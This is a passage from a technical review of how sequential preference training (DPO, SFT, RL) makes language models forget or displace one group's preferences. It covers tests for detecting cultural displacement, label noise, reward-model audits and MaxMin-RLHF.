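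PCGrad, introduced in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020), applies this in both directions during joint training and leaves gradients unchanged when they don't conflict. In the example, it also turns A's gradient into (1.2, 0.4). A step along the plain sum of the two gradients leaves A's loss unchanged, while a step along the projected sum lowers it by 0.16. B's loss falls by 0.8 either way. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that PCGrad is guaranteed to converge only for two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, a condition that language models don't meet.

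The approximation also misses one way training on B can hurt A. When training on A has converged, g_A is close to zero, so no direction conflicts with it. But A's loss still rises as the weights move away, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Elastic weight consolidation guards against this because F also estimates that curvature.

### Four pairs of objectives, in both orders

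Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, tested what happens when DPO on one preference objective follows DPO on another. They used one 8-billion-parameter Llama model that already followed instructions, and four datasets with two objectives each:

- **HH-RLHF:** helpfulness and harmlessness, with almost entirely different prompts.
- **HelpSteer2:** verbosity and coherence.
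- **PKU-SafeRLHF:** helpfulness and harmlessness, with a very strong safety signal, because many pairs set a refusal against a clearly unsafe answer.
- **UltraFeedback:** instruction-following and honesty, which reward much the same answers.

The second round started from the first round's model and used it as the reference model. For every test, however, the team compared the trained model with the original one. The margin is β (here 0.3) times the amount by which training widened the gap in log-probability between the chosen and rejected responses. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs on which that gap widened. The original model scores a margin of 0 and an accuracy of 50%.

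The table shows results for the objective trained first. The last column shows how that objective's margin changed when the model trained only on the other objective, so it had no earlier round of training to forget.

| Trained first, then second | Margin after first round | Change in second round | Accuracy after each round | Change from training on the second alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 0.93 | −0.22 | 67.0%, 61.4% | −0.36 |
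| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.73 | −0.50 | 66.1%, 55.4% | −0.51 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 4.05 | −0.27 | 86.1%, 80.1% | −0.36 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 0.93 | −0.21 | 66.0%, 57.0% | −0.005 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 14.07 | +2.86 | 95.6%, 95.9% | +1.32 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 0.62 | +0.61 | 67.3%, 57.4% | +0.76 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 8.20 | +6.92 | 85.1%, 87.8% | +6.15 |
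| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 5.33 | +7.78 | 82.4%, 84.1% | +7.47 |

The largest proportional loss was in HH-RLHF, where training on harmlessness after helpfulness cut the helpfulness margin by 68.8%. Training in the opposite order cut the harmlessness margin by only 23.6%. Accuracy stayed above 50% even in the worst case, so the forgetting was partial. In UltraFeedback, training on either objective improved the other, and training on instruction-following alone raised accuracy on honesty to 84.3%.

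The last two columns of margins have the same sign in all eight rows and are of similar size in most. The second round therefore had roughly the same effect on the first objective as the same data would have had on a model never trained on that objective. If this holds more widely, a developer could forecast much of the loss from an ordinary transfer matrix before doing any sequential training. Coherence is the exception. Training on verbosity alone hardly affected it, but training on verbosity after coherence lowered its margin by 0.21.

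Margin and accuracy can also move in opposite directions. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by 9.9 points. Large gains on some pairs evidently outweighed losses on many others. Bhandari and colleagues treat the fall in accuracy as the better evidence.

#### Which pairs changed

To see which pairs changed, the team measured how much more probability per token the model gave the chosen response in each pair than the rejected one. They sorted the pairs into quarters by the size of this gap after the first round. In the next table, a positive number means the gap widened during the second round.

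| Trained first, then second | Pairs that gained | Average change, lowest quarter | Average change, highest quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, helpful | 47.5% | −0.025 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, harmless | 39.3% | 0.000 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, coherence | 60.9% | −0.011 | +0.083 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, verbosity | 43.1% | +0.035 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, helpful | 71.8% | +0.032 | +0.151 |
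| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, harmless | 51.3% | +0.017 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, honesty | 80.8% | +0.106 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, instructions | 78.3% | +0.019 | +1.027 |

Harmlessness training on HH-RLHF did the most damage to the helpfulness preferences that the model held most firmly. Some of this is expected, because firm preferences have more room to weaken. But in UltraFeedback the firmest preferences strengthened the most, so firmness alone doesn't make a preference fragile. Even in UltraFeedback, preferences weakened on about a fifth of the pairs while the average rose steeply.

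After coherence training, the margin and accuracy for the verbosity preference fell, but 60.9% of its pairs improved on the pair-level measure. The margin adds up log-probabilities over a whole response, while the pair-level measure averages them per token, so the two can diverge when the responses differ in length, as they usually do in pairs about verbosity.

All these figures come from a single run per order, so small differences such as 47.5% against an even split may be chance.

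#### What the gradients showed

Bhandari and colleagues conclude that direct opposition between harmlessness and helpfulness training is probably not the main reason helpfulness fell. Direct opposition should have given the two gradients a clearly negative cosine. They compared the gradients at intervals during the second round, and the average cosine was between −0.007 and +0.028 in all eight orders, so the gradients were nearly perpendicular. If the gradients are equally long, a cosine of −0.007 means that the first objective loses 0.7% of what the second gains. But in HH-RLHF, the helpfulness margin fell by about half as much as the harmlessness margin rose. They suggest that the cause may instead be drift, a difference in the strength of the two signals, or the absence of the old data.

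This rules out strong opposition better than weak, persistent opposition. The team took only five to eight measurements per run, and noise in small batches pulls the measured cosine towards zero. If the consistent part made up a tenth of each gradient's length, a true cosine of −0.7 would be measured as −0.007. Aimless drift also fits poorly with the last column of the first table, where the same data pushed the other objective in the same direction from two starting points.

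The team's further evidence that the second round of training didn't reverse the first is weaker than it looks. They trained LoRA adapters, small sets of added weights that leave the original model frozen, and found that the second round changed the adapter's weights in a direction at right angles to the weights after the first round. But the length of that first-round weight vector was between 48.8 and 49.4 for every dataset, and the random values from which LoRA normally starts would already have a length of about 48.9 at these settings. The comparison was therefore mostly with random numbers, not with what the first round had taught.

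Conflict may also matter more in other settings. Sun and colleagues stripped each safety update of the directions that affected general abilities, and the average gain from SFT followed by DPO rose from 34.0% to 42.7% for a Qwen model. *LifeAlign* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) combines a similar projection with replay of old preference pairs.

### From behaviours to groups of people

Helpfulness and coherence are behaviours, and none of these experiments trained a model on one population's preferences and then on another's. Bhandari and colleagues also found no pairs in HH-RLHF that had opposite labels under the two objectives, whereas two groups give opposite labels to the pairs they disagree on.

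When A and B choose different responses from a pair, their DPO gradients point in exactly opposite directions. Let d be the model's implied score for the first response minus its score for the second. If A chose the first response and B the second, the loss is −log σ(d) for A and −log σ(−d) for B. A's loss falls as d rises and B's falls as d drops, so the cosine between their gradients is −1, and projection would remove B's entire update.

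Two groups' total gradients can still align over a whole batch when the groups disagree on many of its pairs. Suppose A and B label the same 1,000 pairs, agreeing on 700 and disagreeing on 300, as in the earlier example. If every pair's gradient has the same length and different pairs' gradients are unrelated, the cosine between the groups' total gradients is 0.7 − 0.3 = +0.4. PCGrad would therefore detect no conflict and change nothing. Training on B's labels would then improve the model's average match with A's preferences while reversing them on the 300 disputed pairs. To protect A's preferences on those pairs, a developer would have to compare the groups' gradients on them alone.

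*Collaborative Personalized Preference Alignment for LLMs under Data Deficiency* (Yang, Yuan and Yang, 2026) deals more directly with differences between people. It considers users who all value the same things, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, but in different proportions. When an update to a shared model averages over users, its effect on each user is the sum of that user's own contribution and everyone else's. If most users care almost only about harmlessness, their contribution can outweigh that of someone who cares mainly about helpfulness and move the model away from the balance that person wants.

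The experiments with behaviours do support some expectations about groups. The order of training probably matters, so a developer can't assume that training on group A and then B will harm results for A as much as the reverse order would harm results for B. Training on one group should usually help another that mostly agrees with it, as happened with the UltraFeedback objectives. But the losses measured in HH-RLHF can't tell a developer how much training on, say, Japanese users' preferences would harm results for Brazilian users. The closest evidence on that comes from Liu and colleagues' survey experiments, where a second round of SFT was enough to reverse the model's party opinions.

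### How much ordinary post-training forgets

Harmon and colleagues tested how developers' usual methods affect knowledge from pretraining, using nearly 30 combinations of model and training method and 12 public benchmarks. Most forgetting was low to moderate, and larger models usually forgot less. Base models trained to follow instructions or to reason forgot the most in the categories of culture and general knowledge, but improved in mathematics and logic. A loss of cultural knowledge could hurt B's users even when no other group's norms replace theirs.

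Some of the apparent forgetting was a change in answer format. One family of programming models answered multiple-choice questions with numbers instead of the required letters, so the test marked their answers wrong even when they were otherwise correct.

Harmon and colleagues found SFT and reinforcement learning so similar that they reported the two together. But Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) found a clear difference in a controlled comparison, *RL's Razor*. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, science questions or software tool use. For the same gain on the new task, GRPO kept nearly all of the model's earlier abilities, while SFT lost many. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) also reports negligible loss of instruction-following after reinforcement learning.

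Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to how far each method moves the model. Reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already gives, so it tends to find, among many good solutions, one close to the original model. SFT pulls the model towards whatever answers the examples contain. In the language-model experiments, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on prompts from the new task, explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

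In a small image network it explained 96%, compared with 58% for the best measure of change in the weights. The network had to classify digits as even or odd, and any even digit counted as a correct answer for an even one. When the team used SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's original outputs, the network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So the choice of target answers mattered more than the algorithm.

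DPO learns from responses collected beforehand, so it may behave more like SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues found that SimPO, a similar method, behaved more like SFT on the science questions. A method that learned only from the model's own correct answers behaved like GRPO, which suggests that the source of the answers matters more than whether training uses bad examples.

This explanation depends on the new task having many acceptable answers, some of them close to what the model already does. Most requests are like that, so reinforcement learning on B's preferences might well preserve A's on unrelated prompts. But on a disagreement pair, a model has to stop giving A's answer to satisfy B. If the A-trained model never samples B's answer, reinforcement learning preserves A's preference only because it fails to learn B's, as happened with GRPO in the survey experiments.

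Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, argue that forgetting is not inherent to SFT but results from its settings, above all the learning rate, which controls the size of each step. When they trained a Qwen model to use tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced its score on the new task by 1.0 point but preserved 9.3 points more on a set of older abilities. On general-knowledge questions, well-tuned SFT matched GRPO's gain with essentially no forgetting. A model trained with well-tuned SFT also learned science and then tool use without losing the science.

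The result varies. On bar-exam questions, SFT gained 23.3 points and lost 9.9 on older abilities. Self-distillation, which trains the model on its own answers under the guidance of a copy that has seen the example, gained 26.7 and lost 5.4. Joshi and colleagues also did not test DPO. Still, a developer who chooses settings only by how well the model matches B may lose much of A's preferences for a gain too small for B's users to notice.

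### Suppressed or erased

A model that stops giving A's answers may have lost the ability to produce them, or it may just have stopped using it. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) separate the two cases in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, using an invented language in which every symbol has several equivalent spellings. They trained a model on all the spellings, then continued on text that used only half of them. The model soon stopped writing the missing spellings, but it could still read them and internally still treated them as equivalent to the others. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training.

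A small model trained on English and French showed the same sequence. During further training on English alone, it stopped writing French long before step 100, but its internal representation of French deteriorated only after about step 100. If the team reintroduced French to the training before then, the model recovered it immediately. If they waited, it relearned French much more slowly.

In the invented language, suppression and loss of the representation also depend differently on the learning rate. Cutting the rate to a third makes suppression take three times as many steps, as expected if every step pushes the same way. Loss of the representation takes nine times as many, which fits an accumulation of random movements. A lower rate therefore lengthens the period in which the model has adopted the new behaviour but still has the representation needed for the old one.

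This might explain Joshi and colleagues' results, but two of their findings fit it poorly. The distance the weights moved didn't distinguish runs with severe forgetting from runs without it, and smaller batches, whose gradients are noisier, didn't increase forgetting. Luo and colleagues also studied only SFT, and preference training may follow a different timetable.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) describe a similar division for facts in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. Training on new facts shifts the representations of all the old ones in a common direction, which hides them but preserves their relations to each other. Recall of the old facts can collapse and then recover while the model trains only on new facts. Changes specific to individual facts build up more slowly, and only these cause permanent loss.

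Three kinds of test can reveal a preference that the model still holds but doesn't express.

*Prompting* takes the least work. The developer asks the same question in other words, scripts or languages, and if A's answer reappears, training had not erased it. If it doesn't, the developer may have tried the wrong prompt. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model trained in English to forget certain information passed the test of forgetting in English, Spanish, Italian and romanised Hindi, but failed it in Hindi script. Prompts that state what A wants are less informative, because a model that never trained on A's preferences could follow them too.

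*Steering*, which Han and colleagues used to recover local answers, can reveal preferences that no prompt brings out. But the added signal might create the preference rather than uncover it, so the developer should apply the same signal to a model that never learned from A.

*Relearning* measures how quickly the preference returns. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (2025), a model's accuracy on an old task fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps of new training. The model was then retrained on half of the old data and tested on the other half, which it could answer only if the knowledge had survived. *Lost but not erased* (2026) counts the training steps that speech models need to regain a forgotten first language and compares that count with the number counterpart models need.

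That comparison is essential for preferences because a model can guess many of A's choices about family duty from 50 others, whereas it can't work out one person's birthday from another's. Fast improvement on A's held-out pairs may therefore be ordinary learning. A fair test would train one model on A and then B, train another on B alone, and then train both on the same half of A's pairs. If the first model reached 75% accuracy on the held-out pairs after 100 training pairs and the second needed 400, the difference would be a trace of the old preference.

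The survey experiments include a rough version of this test using real groups' answers. Some Democratic-leaning models had first been trained on Republican answers, while others had been Democratic throughout. A small set of Republican examples changed more answers in the models that had started with Republican training, so some of their original preference had probably remained after they came to lean Democratic.

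A suppressed preference is as useless to a user in group A as an erased one, because she won't steer or retrain the model. But it is easier for the developer to restore, perhaps with a small sample of A's old preference pairs. It can also reappear after a later update unrelated to either group, so B's users could again get advice that reflects A's preferences.

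## How to detect that one group's norms have displaced another's

After training on group A's preferences, a model can still pick the response group B prefers on most test pairs even if it has stopped following B's norms. If A and B agree on 80% of the pairs, a model that always follows A scores 80% on B's test but 0% on the pairs where the groups differ. A model that errs on a random fifth of all pairs also scores 80% on B's test, but it scores 80% on the disputed pairs as well. B's users would find this second model a bit unreliable, while the first would give them A's answer whenever the two groups want different things.

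### Seven countries and one general model

In *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, Deepak and colleagues (2026) separated country-specific preference pairs from the rest in real data. They turned ratings by PRISM participants from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada into preference pairs. They then tuned one reward model per country, each starting from the same small, open, general reward model from the OpenAssistant project. They called a test pair country-specific if the general model gave a higher score to the response the participant didn't choose. By that definition, the general model's accuracy is 0% on the country-specific pairs and 100% on the rest.

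The table gives averages over the seven countries. The last column follows from the other two and each country's share of country-specific pairs.

| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs where the label contradicts the general model | Pairs where it matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| General model, untuned | 58.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Tuned on all of a country's pairs | 62.1% | 27.4% | about 87% |
| Tuned only on contradicting pairs | 46.9% | 63.0% | about 36% |

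Ordinary tuning raised the average by 3.6 points. But on the pairs where a country's participants had rejected the general model's choice, the tuned models still made that choice 73% of the time. They did better than the general model, which scored zero on those pairs, but the result shows how much of a general model's preferences can survive tuning on a country's own data.

A high score on pairs where participants disagreed with the general model means little without the score on pairs where they agreed with it. The models in the bottom row had trained only on pairs where the right answer was the opposite of the general model's. They reversed its choice on 63% of the pairs where participants disagreed with it, but also on 64% of the pairs where participants agreed. On average, they had learned to contradict the general model without learning when a Chilean or a Canadian would, so the 63.0%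 is not an improvement for the seven countries. Ordinary tuning reversed fewer choices but was more selective, reversing 27% where participants disagreed with the general model and 13% where they agreed.

Oh and colleagues' own method, SCPO, tries to learn the differences without this side effect. It drops pairs on which the general model already agrees firmly with the country's label, and gives each remaining pair a weight in the loss:

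weight = min(1, exp((r of the chosen response − r of the rejected one) / β))

Here r is the general model's score. If that model scores the rejected response 1.4 points higher than the chosen one, the pair gets a quarter of its usual weight at β = 1. With that β and a filter that kept 58% of the training pairs, the method reached 63.7% on all test pairs and 29.0% on the contradicting ones. Training on the same number of randomly picked pairs, with the same weights, reached 60.3% and 20.6%, so the filter's choice of pairs helped. With a larger reward model, Tülu 3, the full method scored slightly below the untuned model.

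The weights are based on a guess that the sharpest disagreements are mostly mistakes or bad answers. Where that guess is wrong, the method gives less weight to the preferences that B holds most firmly against the mainstream.

### How much of the disagreement is noise

In Oh and colleagues' data, 41% of test pairs contradicted the general model, which is surely too many for national culture to explain. For example, one Chilean participant used a slider to score two answers about why not to cheat in an exam, giving them 94 and 93. The general model favored the answer with the lower score, so the one-point difference counted as a Chilean preference. One of the most extreme disagreements involved a reply about slices of cheesecake that ended in program code.

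People also contradict themselves. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that when PRISM participants rated nearly the same thing twice, the ratings differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of cases. In 44 cases the prompt and response were identical, and the team judged that 25 of these involved no real preference. In one of them, a participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, a dataset of harm ratings, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls and 0 to the same request in other words.

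In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated their pairwise comparisons after three days. They chose the same side in 68% of the 75 cases, and in 59% of those where their first preference had been slight.

Ten people can't settle the rate, but 68% is a convenient figure for working out what noise does to a test. If each label reverses the real preference with probability e, two labels match with probability e² + (1 − e)², which is 0.68 when e = 0.2. Suppose A and B really agree on 80% of pairs, everyone within a group shares the same preference, and every label has this error rate. With one label from each group, the labels differ on

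0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 39% of pairs

Only the second term comes from real disagreement, so about two thirds of the pairs that appear to show disagreement are noise. Taking a majority vote among several labels per group reduces this noise, but slowly.

| Labels per group | Pairs on which the groups seem to differ | Share of those that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 35% |
| 3 | 31% | 52% |
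| 5 | 27% | 67% |
| 9 | 22% | 86% |

Members of real groups disagree with each other, so real tests need more labels than this. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) found that preference ratings needed three to four raters per item to be moderately reliable, and that good reliability cost about nine times as much as using a single rater.

Label noise also changes how to interpret a score. On the single-label disagreement pairs in this example, a model that always followed B's real preferences would match only 65% of B's labels, and one that always followed A's would match 35%. A developer who saw 35% might conclude that the model still followed B about a third of the time, even though A's preferences had completely displaced B's.

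Disputed items are worth keeping, because some of the disagreement is real. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, studied HateXplain, a set of 20,148 posts that three people each marked as hateful, offensive or normal. The raters also highlighted the words behind their decision. When two of them split between "hateful" and "offensive", their highlights overlapped by 0.59 on a scale from 0 to 1, about the same as when they agreed (0.57). If the splits came from careless reading, the highlights would presumably have overlapped less.

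A classifier trained on the majority labels was right on 69% of test posts overall, but its accuracy was 80% on unanimous posts and 58% on disputed ones. Some of that gap is unavoidable, since a label that won by two votes to one is an unreliable standard. The dataset has no information about the raters, so it can't show whether the outvoted ones belonged to any particular group.

Removing unreliable raters reduces noise, but it also makes the standard stricter. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters judged content 13 points more harmful on average, and when Ghafouri and colleagues filtered out the least consistent people, the majority's verdict reversed on 19% of prompts.

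### A test for displacement

A developer who plans to train a model on group A's judgements and release it to users in group B has to start testing for displacement before training begins.

The developer recruits people from both groups and holds some out for testing, so that nobody labels both training and test data. Splitting the data by pair of responses instead would let a model score well by learning one person's habits. The held-out raters from both groups then judge the same pairs, in which the responses differ in values as well as polish.

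Asking members of each group to choose between responses is better than comparing the groups' average ratings, because people use rating scales differently. In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) estimated how each PRISM participant used the 100-point scale, and correcting for this cut the error in predicting their scores by 8.6%. Accuracy in predicting which of two responses a participant rated higher stayed at 68.3%, since shifting or stretching one person's scores doesn't change their order. Demographic attributes explained very little of the variation in how people used the scale, so this variation would probably add noise to a comparison between groups more than bias it.

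To find the disagreement pairs, the developer collects several labels from each group in two batches, using the first to identify pairs on which the two majorities differ and the second to check that they still do. If A's raters split 3 to 2 one way and B's split 3 to 2 the other, the difference may well disappear in the second batch. A general reward model is a poor substitute for A's raters, because B's disagreement with it may only reflect the model's mistakes.

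Every model in the comparison should start from the same checkpoint. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on identical preference data from two starting points, a Llama model and a Gemma model. Each reward model then scored every token in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama versions gave higher rankings to words about freedom and achievement, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The gap narrowed over the first third of training and then stopped narrowing. Closing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs, which still didn't close a similar gap between these models and reward models built on Qwen. If a developer trained group A's model from Llama and group B's from Gemma, some of the apparent difference between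 the groups would come from the base models.

The developer fills in a transfer matrix for the starting model and again after every training stage, with separate figures for agreed and disputed pairs. This can show, for instance, that B's match had already fallen during SFT. If A's score falls along with B's, the training has probably damaged the model in general. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* makes a similar check by tracking whether a reward model's accuracy on its own training source has dropped. The developer can also use measures from earlier sections, such as sorting pairs by how strong each of the model's preferences was, scoring the diversity of its answers, or comparing gains on universal questions with losses on local ones.

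On a disputed pair, a model that doesn't pick B's choice must pick A's, but a model that writes freely can also refuse, ramble or say something that neither group wants. The developer should therefore have held-out raters from both groups judge the model's own answers to the disputed prompts. Suppose B's raters approved of 60% of the answers before training and 45% after. If A's raters like most of the new answers that B's raters reject, A's norms have replaced B's, but if A's raters reject them too, the model has got worse in some other way.

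Evaluators should also run each prompt with and without a sentence saying that the user belongs to B. If the daughter who asks about the family shop gets the answer B prefers only after she says where she is from, the model can still give that answer but defaults to A's. If she doesn't get it even then, she has no easy way to get it. A third version of the prompt, with an irrelevant detail of the same length instead, shows how much of the change comes from the extra words alone. B's raters also have to judge the answers to the prompts that state the user's identity, because the model may respond with a stereotype of B.

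The last piece is a control. From the same checkpoint, the developer trains another model on the same prompts and the same number of pairs, with labels from a mixture of A's and B's raters. Preference training changes a model's tone and length whoever supplies the labels, and the control shows how much of B's loss comes from that. These invented figures give the share of pairs on which each model matches B:

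| | Agreed pairs | Disputed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 70% | 60% |
| After training on A's raters | 84% | 40% |
| After training on mixed raters | 83% | 56% |

On the pairs where the two groups disagree, the model's agreement with group B falls by 20 points when it is trained on group A's labels and by 4 points when it is trained on the mixed labels, so 16 points of the drop come from who the raters were. Repeating each run with several random seeds would show whether a 16-point gap could be due to chance.

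### How many pairs the test needs

Smaller losses take a surprising amount of data to detect. Suppose B's match on disputed pairs falls from 60% to 55%, and the developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual 5% significance level. With one sample of pairs for the model before training and a separate one for the model after, each sample needs

n = (1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.55 × 0.45) / 0.05² ≈ 1,530 pairs

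The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% chance of detection.

Testing both models on the same pairs can need far fewer. Pairs on which both models match B, or both miss, say nothing about the change, and a hard pair is hard for both. The sampling error then depends on d, the share of pairs on which exactly one of the two models matches B:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.842)² × d / 0.05²

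If d is 10%, with 7.5% of pairs lost and 2.5% gained, the test needs about 310 pairs. If d is 20%, it needs about 630. Light training usually leaves a model similar to its starting point, which keeps d small. If the two models' results were completely unrelated, d would be 49%, and the test would again need about 1,540 pairs.

All of these are disputed pairs. If a fifth of candidate pairs are disputed, finding 310 disputed pairs takes about 1,550 candidates, each with several labels from both groups. Multiple pairs from the same rater or about the same prompt provide less information than the formula assumes, so a careful developer would collect more.

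Most existing tests are small by this standard. Oh and colleagues had about 210 contradicting pairs for Chile and 59 for Mexico. With 59 pairs and d at 20%, a test could reliably detect only changes of about 16 percentage points or more, so their seven-country averages are more trustworthy than the figures for any one country.

### Auditing a reward model's opinions

Because human labels are so expensive, researchers have looked for cheaper signs that a model favours one group. One approach is to give a reward model survey questions. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, took questions from Pew's surveys of Americans, among other sources, and had seven open reward models score every possible answer. A reward model can't refuse to answer or wander off the subject, which avoids two common problems with surveying chat models. Elle turned the scores into shares,

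share of an answer = exp(its score) / sum of exp(score) over all the answers

and compared these with the shares of each demographic group that chose each answer. An alignment of 1 means that the two sets of shares are identical.

How well a reward model matched people overall depended mostly on the model, with alignment ranging from 0.73 to 0.93 for PRISM participants as a whole. But the models tended to match the same groups better, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 on the Pew questions. They came closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education, unlike the chat models in most studies.

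That result may be partly due to the formula. If a reward model scores "yes" 0.2 points above "no", the formula converts those scores to 55% and 45%. If one group splits evenly and another says yes by 80 to 20, the model is closer to the evenly split group, although it favors the same answer as the other. A reward model whose scores differ little will therefore seem to match whichever groups are most divided. Several such models could produce the same ranking of groups by similarity even if their highest-scoring answers differed on every question. To look for displacement, a developer could check which answer gets the highest score before and after training, since that doesn't depend on how widely the scores are spread.

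Elle also added a description of a group to the prompt, in three formats. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15 on a standardised scale), and most of the reward models matched the group better without the description. If this holds for newer reward models, adding a description won't undo displacement. But newer models may respond better than the seven tested, which date from 2023, and Elle mostly used one question format.

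Developers can also use Christian and colleagues' ranking of single words to audit a model without a survey. They can compare the rankings at two checkpoints, and might notice that "family" has fallen below "choice" before any user complains. But a one-word answer can't express a compromise, such as one over a family shop.

Neither audit shows what the finished language model will do. The chat model Starling, for example, didn't pick up its reward model's bias towards the United States.

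### Working out the raters' rules

Raters' labels can also show where two groups are likely to differ before training. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) built a simple model of each rater's decisions. A language model first lists safety-related concepts, such as "mention of a weapon", and the team records which ones each text contains. A small program then learns rules that reproduce one rater's labels. The rules treat a text as safe unless it contains a combination of concepts that leads that rater to call it unsafe.

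To check the method, the team told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one set of labels and drugs as safe in another. The rules learned from each set showed which topic GPT-4o had been told to treat as safe. With five language models as raters, the rules reproduced 71% to 83% of labels on one dataset. They did worse at the most important task, identifying texts the raters had called unsafe, where they caught 47% to 78%.

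In DICES, 123 people each judged the same 350 conversations with a chatbot. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user wrote, although the instructions were to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions would fix that error. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject after an offensive remark instead of challenging it, a situation the instructions didn't cover. A developer who saw only the labels might take either pattern for a difference in values.

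Having raters label the same items again wouldn't reveal that one has misread the task, or that one takes "helpful" to mean "comforting" while another takes it to mean "informative". Each rater would look consistent as long as they read the task the same way every time.

Oesterling and colleagues also compared rules between groups. Millennials were more likely than older raters to object when a chatbot answered a claim that the Earth is flat with friendly remarks about nature. Most groups had rules that flagged conversations the overall majority had called safe. But with hundreds of possible concepts and only 350 conversations, some of these rules probably fit a few cases by chance. The rules can only add reasons to call something unsafe, so if a group finds an answer more acceptable than others do, this shows up only as a missing rule. The rules may be most useful for suggesting topics for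 new disagreement pairs, which new raters from both groups can then confirm or reject.

### What survey questions can add

The quickest check of all is to give the language model itself a values survey before and after training. Its answers, however, depend heavily on how the developer asks. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put ten questions from the Integrated Values Survey to twelve models, with 30 versions of the accompanying instructions and repeated runs. They compared the variation within each model with the variation between models:

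noise-to-signal ratio = (spread over repeated runs + spread over wordings) / spread between models

The ratio was above 1 for 49 of the 117 measurable combinations of model and question. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on a map of cultural values, as far as some countries are from each other.

This ratio is suited to comparing models, and it would be high for twelve models that all gave steady, similar answers. Detecting displacement requires measuring how one model changes during training. Averaging over many wordings of a question can reveal a real change even when single answers are noisy. Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers about whether homosexuality is justifiable had a standard deviation of 1.23 on a ten-point scale across the 30 versions of the question. If those versions were a fair sample of possible wordings, the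 average would have a standard error of only about 0.22, so a shift of a full point would stand out. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses this approach, with 6 to 20 paraphrases of each question, after finding that answers could change with the capitalization of "God" or the spelling of "organisation".

The developer has to word the questions the same way before and after training. *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' political answers in English, Spanish and French, and found that paraphrasing the questionnaire changed the size of some differences between languages and reversed others. A developer who reworded the questions between tests could mistake the effect of the new wording for a change in the model.

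Refusals should be reported separately from answers. In Nguyen and Ahmad's tests, a Llama model refused to answer about homosexuality or abortion under every version of the instructions, and a model built for Arabic refused to answer about national pride. These are among the questions on which groups differ most. If training on group A's preferences makes a model refuse them more often, a developer who leaves refusals out of the average will miss the change.

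The format of the questions can also affect the results. *GYROval* reviews conflicting evidence on whether multiple choice exaggerates or understates the cultural leanings in a model's free-form answers. People's answers also depend on how a question is asked. In a pilot for *LKValues* (2026), a survey of values in Sri Lanka, many respondents rated "political freedom" as not very important but supported it when the question described a concrete situation. Asking a model what the daughter should do about the family shop may likewise reveal more than asking how important it is to obey one's parents.

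## Methods for keeping several groups' preferences in one system

The methods for serving several groups differ mainly in how much of the system the groups share. At one extreme, every user gets the same model and developers change only the training objective. At the other, each group has its own set of weights, and the system has to choose which set to use for each user.

### Raising the worst-off group's reward

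No single reward score can fit two groups that disagree. In the earlier example, 90% of A's raters and 15% of B's choose "follow your own plans". A reward model fitted only to A's choices would score that option 2.20 points above the alternative, while one fitted only to B's would score it 1.73 points below. Any single score difference is therefore wrong by at least 1.97 points for one of the groups, however much data the developers collect.

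MaxMin-RLHF, a method from 2024, therefore trains one reward model per group and looks for the policy that does best by whichever group has the lowest reward. Mukherjee and colleagues give the objective, in which r_u is group u's reward:

maximise over π: min over groups u of [average r_u(y) − β × KL(π, π₀)]

In practice, reinforcement learning uses the reward of the group with the lowest average.

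The max-min objective doesn't include group size, so everyone outside the worst-off group can lose a lot. Suppose groups A and B each want only their own answer, and everyone values getting it equally. The max-min policy gives each answer half the time, which satisfies 50% of users, even if 99% of users belong to A and always giving A's answer would have satisfied 99%.

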